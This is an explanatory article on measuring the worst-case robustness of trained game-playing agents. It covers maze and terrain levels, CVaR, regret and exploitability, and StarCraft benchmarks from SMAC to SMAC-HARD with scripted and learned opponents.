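# Testing the robustness of trained game-playing agents with scripted opponents and generated scenarios

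## How a trained game-playing agent is tested

Robustness testing measures how badly a trained game-playing agent can do, which complements measures of its average performance. The agent is a computer program that has learned a game by playing it many times, usually through reinforcement learning, in which it receives a numerical reward for good outcomes and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Developers commonly report how often the finished agent beats one programmed opponent, or how many levels it completes from a fixed list. An agent can score close to 100% on such a test and still fail almost every time in a situation the test did not contain. To find these situations, researchers generate many levels, vary the opponent or train a new one, and search for the combinations in which the agent does worst.

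### Levels, opponents and scenarios

In a simple maze game, a mouse starts on one square of a grid, a piece of cheese lies on another, and walls block some of the squares between them. The mouse moves one square per turn and wins if it reaches the cheese within 50 turns. An episode is one complete game. The mouse's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next move. In a trained agent, the policy is a neural network. It may assign probabilities to several moves and pick among them according to those probabilities, so the same agent can win one episode and lose the next from the same starting position.

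In a maze game with a mouse and cheese, the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese can all vary. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, call such open settings the free parameters of the environment. A level is one complete setting of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes 122 levels of a game of this kind, with the same walls and the same starting square for the mouse, that differ only in where the cheese is. The researchers ran each trained policy for 512 steps on every level and coloured each square by the policy's average reward per episode with the cheese there. The coloured maze shows which cheese positions defeat the agent, a detail that a single percentage for all 122 levels would hide.

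Suppose the maze also contains a cat that steps towards the mouse every turn. This cat is a scripted opponent, which means it follows hand-written rules and does not learn. A programmer could also script a cat that waits beside the cheese, or train a second neural network to play the cat. A scenario is a level and the opponent in it, or just the level in a one-player game.

A test has to vary level and opponent together, because the difficulty of each depends on the other. The chasing cat is dangerous in an open room, and the waiting cat is dangerous in a maze with a single corridor to the cheese. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) note in *MAESTRO* that in competitive games in general, an empty arena may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding hallways may be hardest against a defensive one.

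### Curricula in training and in testing

A curriculum is a sequence of levels or opponents ordered by difficulty or chosen based on the agent's performance. Curricula are normally used in training. The simplest curriculum of opponents is self-play, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes as playing against copies of oneself, so that the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner.

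Curricula of levels work in a similar way. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. In one, taken from standard practice in robotics, thirty-two copies of a robot practise on the same patch of ground, whose difficulty is set in steps from flat to full strength. The patch becomes one step harder when at least half of the copies succeed, and one step easier when they cover on average less than half of the commanded distance.

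A sequence from easy to hard can also serve as a test. After training, Gilewicz and colleagues froze each policy and raised one feature of the terrain, such as the height of stairs, through six difficulty levels while keeping everything else flat. They call the highest level that a robot still passes half the time its capability envelope. The results are comparable because every robot faces the same six levels and learns nothing from them, whereas in training the difficulty adapts to the robot and the policy changes. An agent's progress through its training curriculum cannot replace such a test, since another agent may have trained on quite different levels.

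### Three choices in every evaluation

Anyone evaluating an agent has to choose which scenarios to allow, how to pick from them, and how to combine the results.

For the mouse, the allowed scenarios might be every arrangement of up to 30 walls on a 15-by-15 grid, with the chasing cat. Raising the limit to 60 walls, or also allowing the waiting cat, creates a different set of scenarios with a different worst case.

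A person, a random generator or an adversary can pick the test scenarios. Curated sets, which are fixed lists of scenarios picked by people, remain common. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed set of hand-made mazes as its "robustness test", with the same start, goal and initial direction in every episode. The paper's training method solves most of these mazes every time, and a maze that several methods always solve cannot show which of them is better. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic objection that hand-designed levels are arbitrary, so performance on them does not represent performance in general. They add that such levels do not test whether an agent copes with the worst levels it could still solve.

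Random sampling cannot replace a curated set of levels for showing how an agent performs on tasks that matter to people, a use that Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge. Dennis and colleagues point out that a generator that places walls uniformly at random seldom produces anything resembling a maze. Random and structured levels can also favour different agents. On three of the five robots in the study by Gilewicz and colleagues, the training method that did best on random terrain did not do best on structured terrain, such as regular stairs and trenches. On one robot, the Unitree Go1, two methods were nearly tied on random levels, solving 61.6% and 62.3% of them, but solved 38.6% and 45.8% of the structured ones.

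An adversary chooses levels or moves to make the tested agent fail. It may be a search algorithm that repeatedly alters a level and keeps the changes that make the agent do worse, or a second neural network trained for the same purpose. An adversary can find a failure that random sampling would almost never hit, but finding it does not show how often it would occur in ordinary play.

### Five ways to combine the results

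Write p(s) for the share of episodes that the agent wins in scenario s, and let the test contain N scenarios.

The **success rate** is the plain average:

success rate = [p(s₁) + p(s₂) + … + p(s_N)] / N

The average win rate does not show how an agent's failures are distributed across scenarios. An agent that wins 85% of episodes in every scenario gets the same average as one that always wins in 85% of the scenarios and always loses in the rest.

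The **minimum** is the result in the agent's worst scenario:

minimum = the smallest of p(s₁), …, p(s_N)

The minimum reflects the agent's performance in only one of the N scenarios. If those scenarios are the whole allowed space, the minimum is the agent's worst-case performance. If they are a sample, the agent may perform worse in a scenario outside it.

**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, is a term from finance for the average over the worst part of a distribution:

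CVaR(α) = the average of p(s) over the αN scenarios with the lowest p(s)

The measure covers only the worst α of the results. It equals the success rate when α is 100% and approaches the minimum as α shrinks. The scenarios may differ in their opponents as well as their levels. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) applies the measure to learned attackers and reports the results of five agents against 432 settings of one attack method. According to that paper, the minimum alone can be too conservative where failure is not critical, and a larger α then includes a broader set of attacks.

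**Regret** compares the agent with the best that any player could have done in the same scenario. If p*(s) is the highest success rate that any policy could reach in s, then

regret(s) = p*(s) − p(s)

and the usual summary is the largest regret over all scenarios. Regret leaves out how poor a result is in absolute terms: an agent that wins one episode in a hundred has no regret where nobody could win more. The optimal policy is rarely known, so researchers put another player in the agent's place, a reference policy, and subtract the agent's result from that player's. A weak reference policy makes the measured regret too small.

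**Exploitability** belongs to games with opponents. It rests on the best response, the strategy that does best against one particular fixed agent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for any number of players. For two players, with the agent's policy π in both seats, it reads

exploitability = ½ × {[max u₁(π′, π) − u₁(π, π)] + [max u₂(π, π′) − u₂(π, π)]}

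where u₁ and u₂ are the average payoffs to each seat and each maximum runs over all strategies π′. In words, one seat keeps the agent, a best response takes the other, and the formula records how much more the newcomer earns than the agent would have earned there. The value is zero exactly when the agent's play is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. Exploitability leaves out how likely a real opponent is to find the best response.

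Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a scripted opponent and a best response. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a scripted opponent that always plays scissors, it wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, an average gain of 0.25 per round. This success comes from a flaw in the script. The best response to the agent is to always play paper, which makes it lose half the rounds and win a quarter. Its average loss of 0.25 per round is its exploitability. *Modular Discovery* warns that tests against fixed opponents can also reward brittle agents in larger games.

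Finding an exact best response requires a pass through every possible course of the game, which is impractical in large games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed, in *Approximate Exploitability*, to learn an approximate one with search and reinforcement learning. Freezing the agent simplifies the task because its opponent then in effect faces a one-player game with unchanging rules, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes for a bluffing game. But a learned opponent may miss the best strategy, in which case the measured exploitability is only a lower bound. To tighten the bound, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) finds three candidate responses by different methods and keeps the most successful one.

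### Ten levels, one of them impossible

Suppose a one-player test has ten levels, and the agent always solves levels 1 to 8. It solves level 9 half the time, though a perfect player would always solve it. It never solves level 10, which is impossible because a wall seals off the goal.

The success rate is (8 + 0.5 + 0) / 10 = 0.85, and the minimum is 0. The worst 20% of the levels are levels 9 and 10, so the CVaR at 20% is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. The regret is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on level 9 and 0 − 0 = 0 on level 10, so the largest regret is 0.5. A developer who had picked only levels 1 to 5 for the test set would report a success rate of 100%.

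| Measure | All ten levels | Without level 10 | Curated levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average of the two worst levels | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Largest regret | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The minimum over the ten levels cannot distinguish a perfect agent from one that never moves, because every agent scores 0 on level 10. CVaR is less affected, but even a perfect agent could not exceed 0.5 over the worst 20%, and a second impossible level would reduce every agent's CVaR to 0. Largest regret still differs between the agents. It is 0 for the perfect agent, 0.5 for the agent in the example and 1 for the one that never moves.

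The same problem misdirects an adversary whose only aim is to lower the agent's success rate. Its best choice is level 10, even though failure there reveals nothing about the agent. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with mazes in which the mouse could never reach the goal. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing from level 10, so it chooses level 9 instead.

Dennis and colleagues connect these aims with older rules for decisions under ignorance, where the probabilities of the possible situations are unknown. Random sampling corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all situations as equally likely. Maximizing the lowest payoff is Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and minimizing the largest regret is Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule.

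They also proved a theorem in favour of Savage's rule. Suppose that rewards divide into successes and failures, that the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread within either, and that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. The rule will then select such a policy. In the example, it would select an agent that always solves levels 1 to 9. Maximin would not necessarily do so, because every agent gets 0 on level 10.

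### Finding out which levels are possible

The alternative to regret is to remove the impossible levels before the test. In a plain maze this is easy, because a path-finding program can check whether any route leads to the goal. Rutherford and colleagues define solvable levels this way and compute CVaR only over them. The filter may have to discard many problems. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), a generator draws both the task and the level at random, and most of the resulting problems have no solution.

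A path-finder can't determine whether a level is solvable in a game with complicated physics or a clever opponent. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) approximates the answer by counting a level as unsolvable if no attempt has ever solved it. Gilewicz and colleagues similarly count a level as solvable if at least one trained robot of the same type passes it in at least one episode. They note that the result then depends on which robots they used.

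This shortcut often discards levels that are very hard but possible, so the remaining levels are easier for the agent than the full set of solvable levels would be. If the best available player solves a level 5% of the time and tries it ten times, the chance that it never succeeds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Regret measured against a reference policy has the same weakness, since a level that defeats both the agent and the reference policy counts as zero regret even if a better player could win it.

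### Luck in the worst scenarios

The formulas treat p(s) as known, but a tester sees only a few episodes per level. The levels with the lowest scores can therefore include some where the agent was just unlucky. Gilewicz and colleagues simulated 2,000 levels, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and four episodes, so the CVaR over the worst 25% should have been 0.5. It came out at 0.19 when they calculated it from the same episodes they had used to rank the levels.

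If an agent succeeds half the time on every level, then by chance alone it will have no successes in four episodes on one level in sixteen, and exactly one success on one level in four. These levels make up more than a quarter of the total, so they fill the worst quarter, where the average success rate is about 0.19. Ranking the levels on one set of episodes and scoring them on another corrects this error, and gave 0.49 in the same simulation. Rutherford and colleagues also replay the worst levels before they report a result. Scenarios found by an adversary need to be replayed too, because a search through thousands will turn up some in which the agent was merely unlucky.

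### The space behind the word "robust"

For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Samvelyan defines a robust agent as one that performs well against any opponent in any variation of the environment. Samvelyan and colleagues define the robust policy as the one with the smallest maximum regret across all levels and opponents. Both definitions depend on which opponents and environments are included.

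In the ten-level example, the same agent has a worst-case success rate of 1 if the space is levels 1 to 8, and 0.5 if level 9 is added. The report of 100% on levels 1 to 5 is also correct, but it does not show the lower success rate on level 9. To claim that the mouse is robust, testers would have to state the size of the grid, the number of walls, the squares where the cheese may lie and the cats that may appear. They would also have to state how they searched that space, since a search that finds no failure may have missed one.

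## StarCraft combat against a scripted enemy

StarCraft II is a computer strategy game in which each player builds a base, raises an army and tries to destroy the opponent's. Mikayel Samvelyan and others published the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, in 2019 as a standard test for teams of learning agents. It consists of small battles without bases, each on its own map with fixed terrain, teams and starting places. The name of a map usually gives the teams. In 3m, three marines fight three marines. In 10m_vs_11m, the learners' ten marines fight eleven. In 3s_vs_5z, the learners' three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, fight five zealots, which have to come close to strike.

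Each unit on the learners' side has its own agent, which sees only within a set distance of the unit. At each time step, the agent can stand still, move in one of four directions or attack an enemy in range. All agents in a team receive the same reward, which grows with the damage they do and includes bonuses for kills and for winning. Researchers usually train a new team on each map for two or ten million time steps, then report its win rate over 32 test battles on the same map against the same enemy.

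SMAC is meant for comparing training algorithms. Two of them, QMIX and MAPPO, come up throughout this section. QMIX estimates how much reward the team will get from each action a unit could take, and each unit takes the action with the highest estimate. MAPPO instead adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, in small steps. By the time *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the field, algorithms of both types had reached nearly perfect win rates on most maps.

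### An enemy with a single order

According to SMAC's published description, StarCraft's built-in AI commanded the enemy at the "very difficult" setting. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, doubted this because the enemy units behaved so simply. They took three SMAC maps and replaced the learners with agents that chose actions at random. They fixed the random seed so that runs would differ only if the enemy changed, then tried each difficulty setting. The rewards were equal across all settings to at least ten decimal places. They then removed the AI player, leaving the enemy units without a commander, and the rewards still did not change.

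A short script in each map file orders the enemy units to "attack-move" towards a point, usually where the learners' units start. The enemy units march to the point, attack whatever they meet on the way and stand guard when they arrive. They receive no other order during the battle. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined the map files themselves and describes the same instruction, so the claim about all of SMAC does not rest only on three maps with random agents. A SMAC win rate therefore measures success against enemies following this one order, whatever difficulty setting a paper lists.

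Under this order, marching units that lose sight of the learners' team can walk on to the team's starting point and get stuck there. Deng and colleagues found that trained teams exploit this by hiding at first and then attacking the stranded units one at a time. Many of the teams that win on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the hardest maps, win this way.

### Winning without seeing the battle

Ellis and colleagues investigated how much of the battlefield a team has to see to win. They trained teams whose agents observed only their unit's identity and the current time step, not the position or health of any unit, including their own. If a battle always starts and unfolds in the same way, such a team can win by replaying a memorised sequence of moves. The researchers trained these blind teams with MAPPO, and with QMIX on the maps that the blind MAPPO teams had not completely solved. They compared the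 blind teams with ordinary teams that received SMAC's normal observations.

| Maps | Result of the blind teams |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | MAPPO did as well blind as with sight |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | MAPPO won often, but clearly less than with sight |
| 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 | QMIX did well |
| corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Neither algorithm learned a good policy |

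The blind teams did get some information indirectly. At each step SMAC gives every agent a list of the actions it may take, and the list includes attacking a particular enemy only while that enemy is in range. A policy that always prefers attacking enemy 3, then enemy 5, then walking east can therefore react a little to the battle without observing it. Ellis and colleagues removed the list in a harder version of their own benchmark because agents could use it to infer which enemies they could attack. The blind wins still show that many SMAC maps require very little reaction to events, though they don't prove pure memorisation.

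A second experiment supports this reading. At each moment of a battle, a trained QMIX team estimates the reward still to come. Ellis and colleagues trained another network to reproduce these estimates with every feature of the battlefield hidden. Its error was 5–10% of the average estimate for most of the battle and peaked at about 15%. The battles followed such a regular course that the time step alone almost determined how well the team was doing.

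Because of this regularity, the 32 test battles on one of these maps are close to 32 repeats of a single scenario. In the notation of the previous section, their win rate estimates p(s) for only one s. A team that wins all 32 might still lose if its units started a few steps further apart.

### Random teams and starting places

Ellis and colleagues therefore built SMACv2, which generates a new battle for every episode. StarCraft has three races of units, and SMACv2 uses three unit types from each. It draws each team's units at random, with a fixed probability for each type. The enemy gets the same unit types as the learners, and in unequal battles its extra units come from the same random draw.

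SMACv2 also randomises the starting places, in two ways. In the "reflect" arrangement, the learners' units appear at random points on one side of the map and the enemy's units appear at the mirror-image points on the other. In the "surround" arrangement, the learners start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. The benchmark also replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with ones that differ by unit type, as in the real game. Unlike in SMAC, an agent's starting position and unit type vary unpredictably from battle to battle.

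The blind teams could not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map, even though they still had the list of allowed actions. Ordinary teams also did worse on SMACv2 than on SMAC. After ten million training steps, their win rates were roughly even when the sides were equal in number and very low when the enemy had extra units, especially with 20 units against 23. The low scores are hard to interpret without a reference policy, because some of the random battles may be impossible to win.

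SMACv2 still reports only an average over its battles, and its enemy still follows the default script in the map file.

### New scripts for the enemy

In a first experiment on 10m_vs_11m, Deng and colleagues changed only how the scripted enemy chooses its targets. One script attacked the nearest marine and the other attacked the weakest. After two million steps of training against either script alone, QMIX and MAPPO each won all or nearly all of their battles. When they were trained and tested in an environment that chose between the two scripts at random, QMIX won 36.88% of its battles and MAPPO won 39.38%.

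The two scripts require opposite moves from a wounded marine. Against an enemy that attacks the nearest unit, the wounded marine should fall back and leave healthier marines in front. If the enemy attacks the weakest unit, the wounded marine should move forward and draw fire while the others shoot. A team that could face either script has to work out which one it has met before it can decide how to move its wounded marines.

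The full benchmark, SMAC-HARD, contains a larger set of enemy scripts. Deng and colleagues had language models plan strategies for both sides of a battle, write them as code, and revise them after simulated fights until the win rates stabilized. The environment picks one of the enemy scripts at random, with equal probabilities unless the user changes them.

In their black-box test, they trained teams for ten million steps against ordinary SMAC's default script, then tested them against the new mixture of scripts without further training. The table compares these results with those of teams trained on the mixture for just as long. It includes HAPPO, which is related to MAPPO, and QPLEX, which is related to QMIX.

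| Algorithm | Trained on the mixed scripts | Trained only on the default script |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 58% | 12% |
| MAPPO | 57% | 11% |
| HAPPO | 37% | 5% |
| QPLEX | 33% | 8% |

*Win rate against the mixed scripts, averaged over 23 maps.*

Deng and colleagues report that nearly all algorithms get close to 100% on the original SMAC with the same amount of training. Against the new scripts, all four algorithms scored zero on 12 of the 23 maps.

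The teams that trained on the mixture can serve as reference policies. On the MMM map, QMIX won 99% of its battles after training on the mixture and none after training on the default script, so the regret of the team trained on the default script is at least 0.99. On eight of the 12 maps where every black-box score was zero, at least one algorithm won more than half of its battles after training on the mixture. The failures on these eight maps are good evidence of overfitting, meaning the teams had learned to beat one particular script. The evidence is much weaker on 27m_vs_30m, where no algorithm won more than 12.5% of its battles even after training on the mixture.

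Part of the drop may come from changes that Deng and colleagues made to the game so that scripts could control the enemy. They changed the maps and the way the game processes the two sides' orders, and the black-box scores combine the effect of these changes with the effect of the new scripts.

Some skills carried over. QPLEX teams trained on the default script won 36% of battles when three stalkers faced three zealots, 51% against four zealots and 86% against five. Deng and colleagues explain the rise by the skill each map requires. Three stalkers can beat three zealots with a simple attack that suits the default script. To beat five, they have to "kite", which means retreating while the zealots give chase and shooting between steps, and this works against many enemies. The explanation is plausible and fits MAPPO, which rises from 41% to 54%, but it does not fit QMIX, which does best against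 four zealots, or HAPPO, which drops from 37% to zero.

### Opponents that learn

A set of scripts covers only the behaviour that its writers, human or machine, thought of. In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a learning algorithm control each side. In their "paired" mode, both teams train at the same time. They matched eight algorithms against one another, and each against itself, in seven battles with equal teams. No algorithm was best in all seven. DOP, which like MAPPO adjusts action probabilities directly, led in four for most of the training, and QMIX led in two.

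Li and colleagues also tested five marines against six. COMA had been the weakest algorithm in the equal battles, so they gave it the six marines and had every algorithm play the other side. All of them lost almost every time. Li and colleagues write that nine marines cannot beat ten in StarCraft II. But in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, ten marines beat eleven almost every time when the enemy followed a single script. The comparison is loose, since the numbers of marines differ and COMA kept learning during the test, but it suggests that outnumbered teams win on SMAC largely because the enemy plays badly.

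In a "mixed" mode, a team faces nine fixed opponents in random order: the default script and one trained team from each of the eight algorithms. DOP reached an average win rate of about 80% over ten kinds of battle, but no algorithm got above 50% with five marines against six. When Li and colleagues had teams from different kinds of training fight each other, those trained in the paired or mixed mode won more often than those trained only against the script, and the paired mode did slightly better than the mixed one.

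*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scripted enemy but makes it respond to events. It has twelve battles based on classical Chinese stratagems. In "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao", 14 enemy units attack the learners' main building while the learners' seven zealots are too far away to save it. If the zealots approach the enemy's base, the script sends all 14 attackers back. The enemy's fast vehicles arrive before its marines, so the zealots can defeat the returning units one group at a time.

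Hong and colleagues ran 21 algorithms with default settings on the twelve maps, and nearly 80% of the combinations of algorithm and map produced no wins. One algorithm, RIIT, won 93% of its battles on a map whose intended solution is a surprise attack by burrowing units, but replays showed that its team did not follow that plan. Even the intended solutions depend on knowing how a fixed script will respond. A high win rate on these maps therefore means that the team has found a weakness in the script, though not necessarily the one the designers had in mind.

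In *SLICR*, Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) built the most recent of these benchmarks by extending SMAC-HARD with frozen enemy teams that they had trained with QMIX and two other algorithms. In the "seen" condition, agents are tested against the same opponents they trained against, while in the "unseen" condition all the test opponents are new. Their training method, also called SLICR, adds a network that summarises the opponent's strategy from what the agent has observed and done so far, and the policy can adapt to this summary. They compared SLICR with LIAM, an earlier method that also models opponents.

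On 3s_vs_3z, SLICR won a median of 100% of battles against seen opponents and 86% against unseen ones across ten training runs. LIAM won about 40% against seen opponents and hardly ever against unseen ones. On 3m, SLICR won 99% against seen opponents and 89% against unseen ones, and on 2s3z it won 98% against both. A simpler version of SLICR, with no summary of the opponent, did almost as well (98% and 87% on 3s_vs_3z), so recognising the opponent added little on these maps.

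SLICR's losses against new opponents are far smaller than those in the black-box test of SMAC-HARD, but the two tests differ in difficulty. SLICR trained against a varied set of enemies and fought on three small maps with equal teams. Nobody had trained the unseen opponents to beat SLICR specifically, so its worst-case performance could be much lower.

### Training to beat a script

Li and colleagues tested whether training against varied opponents helps even when the only goal is to beat one known script. Using DOP and QMIX, they trained some teams against the default script alone and others in the mixed mode, where the script was one of nine opponents, and then tested both groups against the script. The teams trained in the mixed mode found winning strategies faster in three of the four kinds of battle. With eight marines a side, the teams trained on the script alone ended with a 100% win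 rate, and the others ended slightly lower.

In the experiment with two targeting scripts, by contrast, teams trained on the mixture did much worse on average against the two scripts than specialised teams did against the script each had trained on. Training against varied opponents seems to help when similar skills work against all of them, but to slow learning when opposite skills are needed, at least within two million steps.

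The card game Big 2 provides a cleaner comparison. Four players each start with 13 cards, and the first to get rid of all of them wins. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, wrote a rule-based player called Smart and trained agents in three ways. Some played against copies of their current selves, some against earlier saved versions of themselves, and some only against Smart. Each agent then played 1,000 games against three Smart players, where an agent as good as Smart would win 25%.

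| Training opponents | PPO | Monte Carlo Q |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Earlier versions | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Smart only | 37.8% | 29.9% |

*Win rate against three Smart players.*

PPO is the single-agent algorithm from which MAPPO derives, and Monte Carlo Q learns from the final scores of complete games. With both algorithms, agents that trained against their current selves and never met Smart beat it more often than agents that trained only against Smart. The proposed explanation is that a predictable opponent leads to the same few kinds of position, so the learner explores too little, while an opponent that improves along with the learner keeps exposing the learner's current mistakes. Patwa points out that with unlimited training, an agent that plays only Smart could in principle learn a best response to it.

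The result is suggestive but has two weaknesses. In self-play the agent controls all four seats and learns from each, while against Smart it learns from only one. Self-play therefore provides roughly four times as many examples from the same number of games, which alone might explain its advantage. Patwa also ran each kind of training only once, and a second run could change the result for either PPO or Monte Carlo Q. Luck with the cards in the 1,000 test games is unlikely to explain the 5.7-point difference for PPO, which has a standard error of about 2.2 points from that luck alone, but it could explain the 2.6-point difference for Monte Carlo Q.

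### The case for scripted opponents

Scripted opponents remain useful because they give the same test every time. When Michalski and colleagues checked this, the same agents with the same random seed earned the same rewards to ten decimal places. If a developer changes the agent and the result changes, the agent must be the cause. Researchers can also compare win rates from two papers published years apart, as long as both used the same map files and settings.

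Learned opponents make such comparisons difficult. When eight algorithms play one another, every win for one is a loss for another, so the average win rate over all pairings cannot exceed 50% and would be the same for eight excellent teams as for eight poor ones. If an opponent keeps learning, a falling win rate may mean that the agent got worse or that the opponent got better. Li and colleagues found that win rates fluctuated in the paired mode but mostly rose steadily against the nine fixed opponents.

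Scripts also save computation, since no second team has to be trained. The enemy's single order was so simple that Michalski and colleagues could rebuild SMAC without StarCraft. Their version, SMAClite, uses about 100 MB of memory, compared with 600 MB for SMAC, and with an optional add-on it takes 17–51% less time per step. The algorithms rank in largely the same order on both.

Scores in SMAClite and the original SMAC are not interchangeable, even though SMAClite copies the enemy script. On the corridor map, where six zealots hold a narrow passage against 24 fast attackers, a team trained in SMAClite earned an average reward of 20.25 in SMAClite but only 4.48 in SMAC. The enemy units had the same order in both, but they were much better at surrounding the zealots in SMAC.

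Finally, people can read a script, which helps them find out why an agent fails. On the map 2m_vs_1z, two marines fight one zealot. The map is easy in SMAC, but none of the five algorithms that Deng and colleagues trained on the mixed scripts won there. Replays showed why. Under the default script, the zealot turns towards whichever marine is shooting, so the marines can take turns shooting and keep it running back and forth. Under the new scripts, it stays with one marine, who has to keep running without a mistake while the other shoots.

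## Mazes and terrain scored on their worst levels

Most of the StarCraft tests change the opponent. A one-player maze has no opponent, so tests change the level instead, and a program can generate thousands of levels. Researchers first used such generators to train agents, with methods called unsupervised environment design. These methods aim to produce agents that can handle the worst solvable levels, but the usual test of the agents did not show whether they could.

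### Training on generated levels

Unsupervised environment design treats training as a game between an agent, which tries to maximise its reward, and an adversary, which chooses the agent's levels. The simplest adversary picks levels at random, which researchers call domain randomisation. An adversary that picks levels to make the agent fail tends to pick impossible ones, so most recent methods use one that picks levels where the agent's regret is high.

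PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a neural network to generate the levels. A second agent plays the same levels, and PAIRED estimates regret as the second agent's best total reward minus the first agent's average. Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws levels at random instead of learning to generate them. It scores them, stores the highest-scoring ones and returns to them during training. ACCEL extends PLR by making small random changes to the stored levels, which can turn easier levels into hard ones.

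In theory, if neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent's largest regret over all levels is as small as it can be. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that nothing guarantees that training reaches this point, and that it probably won't when both sides are neural networks. In their method, NCC, the adversary only adjusts how often each level on a list comes up, and a bonus keeps it from settling on a single level. They prove that NCC converges, but only when the list is fixed, and only to a policy that no small adjustment can improve. A quite different policy might still be better. The proof also doesn't cover the maze agents they trained, because the list changed during training.

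Testers therefore have to measure worst-case performance after training. The usual test was a small set of hand-designed mazes, which Rutherford and colleagues criticised as arbitrary. Such a set can also easily miss a weakness. If an agent fails on 1% of all levels, twelve levels drawn at random have an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of including none of those failures. Hand-picked mazes do better only if their designer correctly guesses which kinds of maze the agent fails on.

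### Scores that follow success

There is a second reason to doubt the promise. True regret is usually unknown, so PLR and ACCEL replace it with scores that they can compute from the agent's own play. Two scores are common, and both use the agent's value estimate, which is its prediction of the reward still to come. One is called MaxMC:

MaxMC = the average over all steps t of [R_max − V(o_t)]

Here R_max is the highest total reward the agent has earned on the level, and V(o_t) is its prediction at step t. The other score, positive value loss, averages how far the results exceeded the prediction, counting steps where they fell short as zero.

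MaxMC fails on levels that the agent has never solved. R_max and the prediction are both low on these levels, so the score is small, even though the true regret is large if a better player could solve the level. The score should also be small on levels that the agent always solves, but this requires an accurate prediction, and an agent that sees just a small part of the maze often predicts badly.

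Rutherford and colleagues checked both scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal on an 11-by-11-metre map. The robot senses the distance to nearby walls with a laser scanner and has to steer and brake like a real vehicle. For an agent trained with PLR, they collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of its success rate from 0 to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate and did not pick out the levels the agent solved only sometimes. Positive value loss picked these out weakly, with so much scatter that many mastered levels scored just as high.

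As a result, these methods spend much of their training on levels from which the agent learns little. On the levels that PLR stored using MaxMC, the agent's average success rate was 84%, and on half of them it was about 98% or more. On ACCEL's stored levels, the average was 97%.

Their own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), uses a simpler score. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the score is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when the agent always or never succeeds. SFL regularly tests the current agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on the highest-scoring ones. The agent's average success rate on the selected levels was 59%.

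To test whether regret itself was a bad target, the researchers also trained agents on levels they had already confirmed were solvable. A perfect player always succeeds on these levels, so 1 − p is close to the true regret. In JaxNav, training on the levels with the highest 1 − p worked about as well as SFL, which suggests that the approximations of regret caused the poor results. This also matters for testing, because a tester who ranked levels by MaxMC would overlook the solvable levels on which the agent never succeeds.

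### Ten thousand levels, played twice

To test the claim of robustness directly, Rutherford and colleagues measure conditional value at risk (CVaR) over generated levels. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Draw random levels until there are 10,000 in which the agent can reach the goal.
2. Let the trained agent play ten episodes on each level and record how many it completes.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates. For α = 1, these are 100 levels.
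4. Let the agent play the selected levels again, and average its success rate over the new episodes only.

They repeat this for several copies of the agent that differ only in their random training seed (ten each in Minigrid and single-robot JaxNav) and report the average results for a range of values of α.

Because a perfect player could complete every remaining level, the gap between the CVaR and 100% is the agent's average regret on its worst levels. The test is therefore close to the theorem's guarantee, though the guarantee concerns the single largest regret rather than an average. The filter is less reliable in a version of JaxNav with four robots because the researchers check each robot's path separately, and robots that each have a free path may still block one another in a narrow corridor.

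Two agents with the same average can score differently on their worst levels. Suppose both succeed in 99% of episodes, but one spreads its failures evenly across levels and the other always fails on the same 100 levels. At α = 1%, the first agent's CVaR is 99% and the second's is 0.

### Results in Minigrid and JaxNav

Minigrid is a grid maze in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it. Most of the training methods that Rutherford and colleagues compared did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, but the SFL agents clearly outperformed all the others on the worst of the random levels.

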